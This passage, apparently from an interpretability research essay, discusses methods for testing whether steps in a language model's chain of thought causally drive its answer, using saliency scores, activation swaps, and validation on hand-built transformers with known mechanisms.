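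Eftekharizadeth went further and used only development questions to select the layer at which a fitted direction best predicts which option the expert named. This prevents choosing a layer because an edit worked there, but in two of the models it selected layers 2 and 3, where the option may simply be easy to read from the text. Choosing the layer by saliency on the development questions would keep this safeguard and favour cells that influence the output.

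The number of runs needed to test every cell rises quickly with the length of the reasoning. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens adds 34,000 cells in a 34-layer model, and testing each with a separate swap would take 34,000 runs for a single question. A gradient gives saliency scores for all of them in one forward pass and one backward pass. Researchers could then test the ten highest-scoring cells, with three controls for each, in 40 edits.

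With a written chain, however, the model has to write a new continuation after each edit, since it could otherwise copy the answer from the old text. At 100 continuations for each of the 40 edits, this takes 4,000 continuations. That is fewer than the roughly 14,400 needed to resample every sentence of a typical chain in *Thought Anchors*, but it is still a lot of computation for one question, and it leaves most cells untested. Using some of the continuations to test randomly chosen cells would give an estimate of how much the saliency scores miss.

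### Testing the procedure on a known mechanism

Researchers can't tell how often the procedure is right on an ordinary language model, because they don't know which steps the model really used, but they can on a model whose weights they set themselves. One example is Li, Liu and colleagues' transformer that evaluates one logic gate per written token. It exists only as a mathematical construction, but every step in it is known.

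A useful test would need at least two such models that give identical answers. One would look up the city's state and then that state's capital. The other would go straight from the city to the capital, and also write the state into a cell that nothing later reads. The procedure should accept "Texas" as a step in the first model and reject it in the second, even though "Texas" is readable in both. A third model with both routes would show whether the procedure still works when a model has a backup route.

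Small models built in this way couldn't explain themselves in words. Researchers could instead supply true and false descriptions and check whether the procedure can distinguish them. This would test the saliency score and the swap, but not the model's self-explanations. To test self-explanations, researchers can plant a cause in a full-sized model, as Eftekharizadeh did. They then know what influenced the answer, but not the route that influence took through the layers.

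Such tests would provide error rates, though these wouldn't settle every case. Suppose the procedure accepts 90% of the steps that the built models use and 10% of those they don't. In a real model where half of the candidate steps are in use, 90% of the accepted ones would be genuine. If only one candidate in ten is in use, the figure drops to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Error rates may also be higher in a trained model, where concepts overlap within a cell and several layers share a single step. Researchers could make the test harder by packing many concepts into fewer dimensions, or by dividing one step among several layers, and see when the procedure starts to fail.
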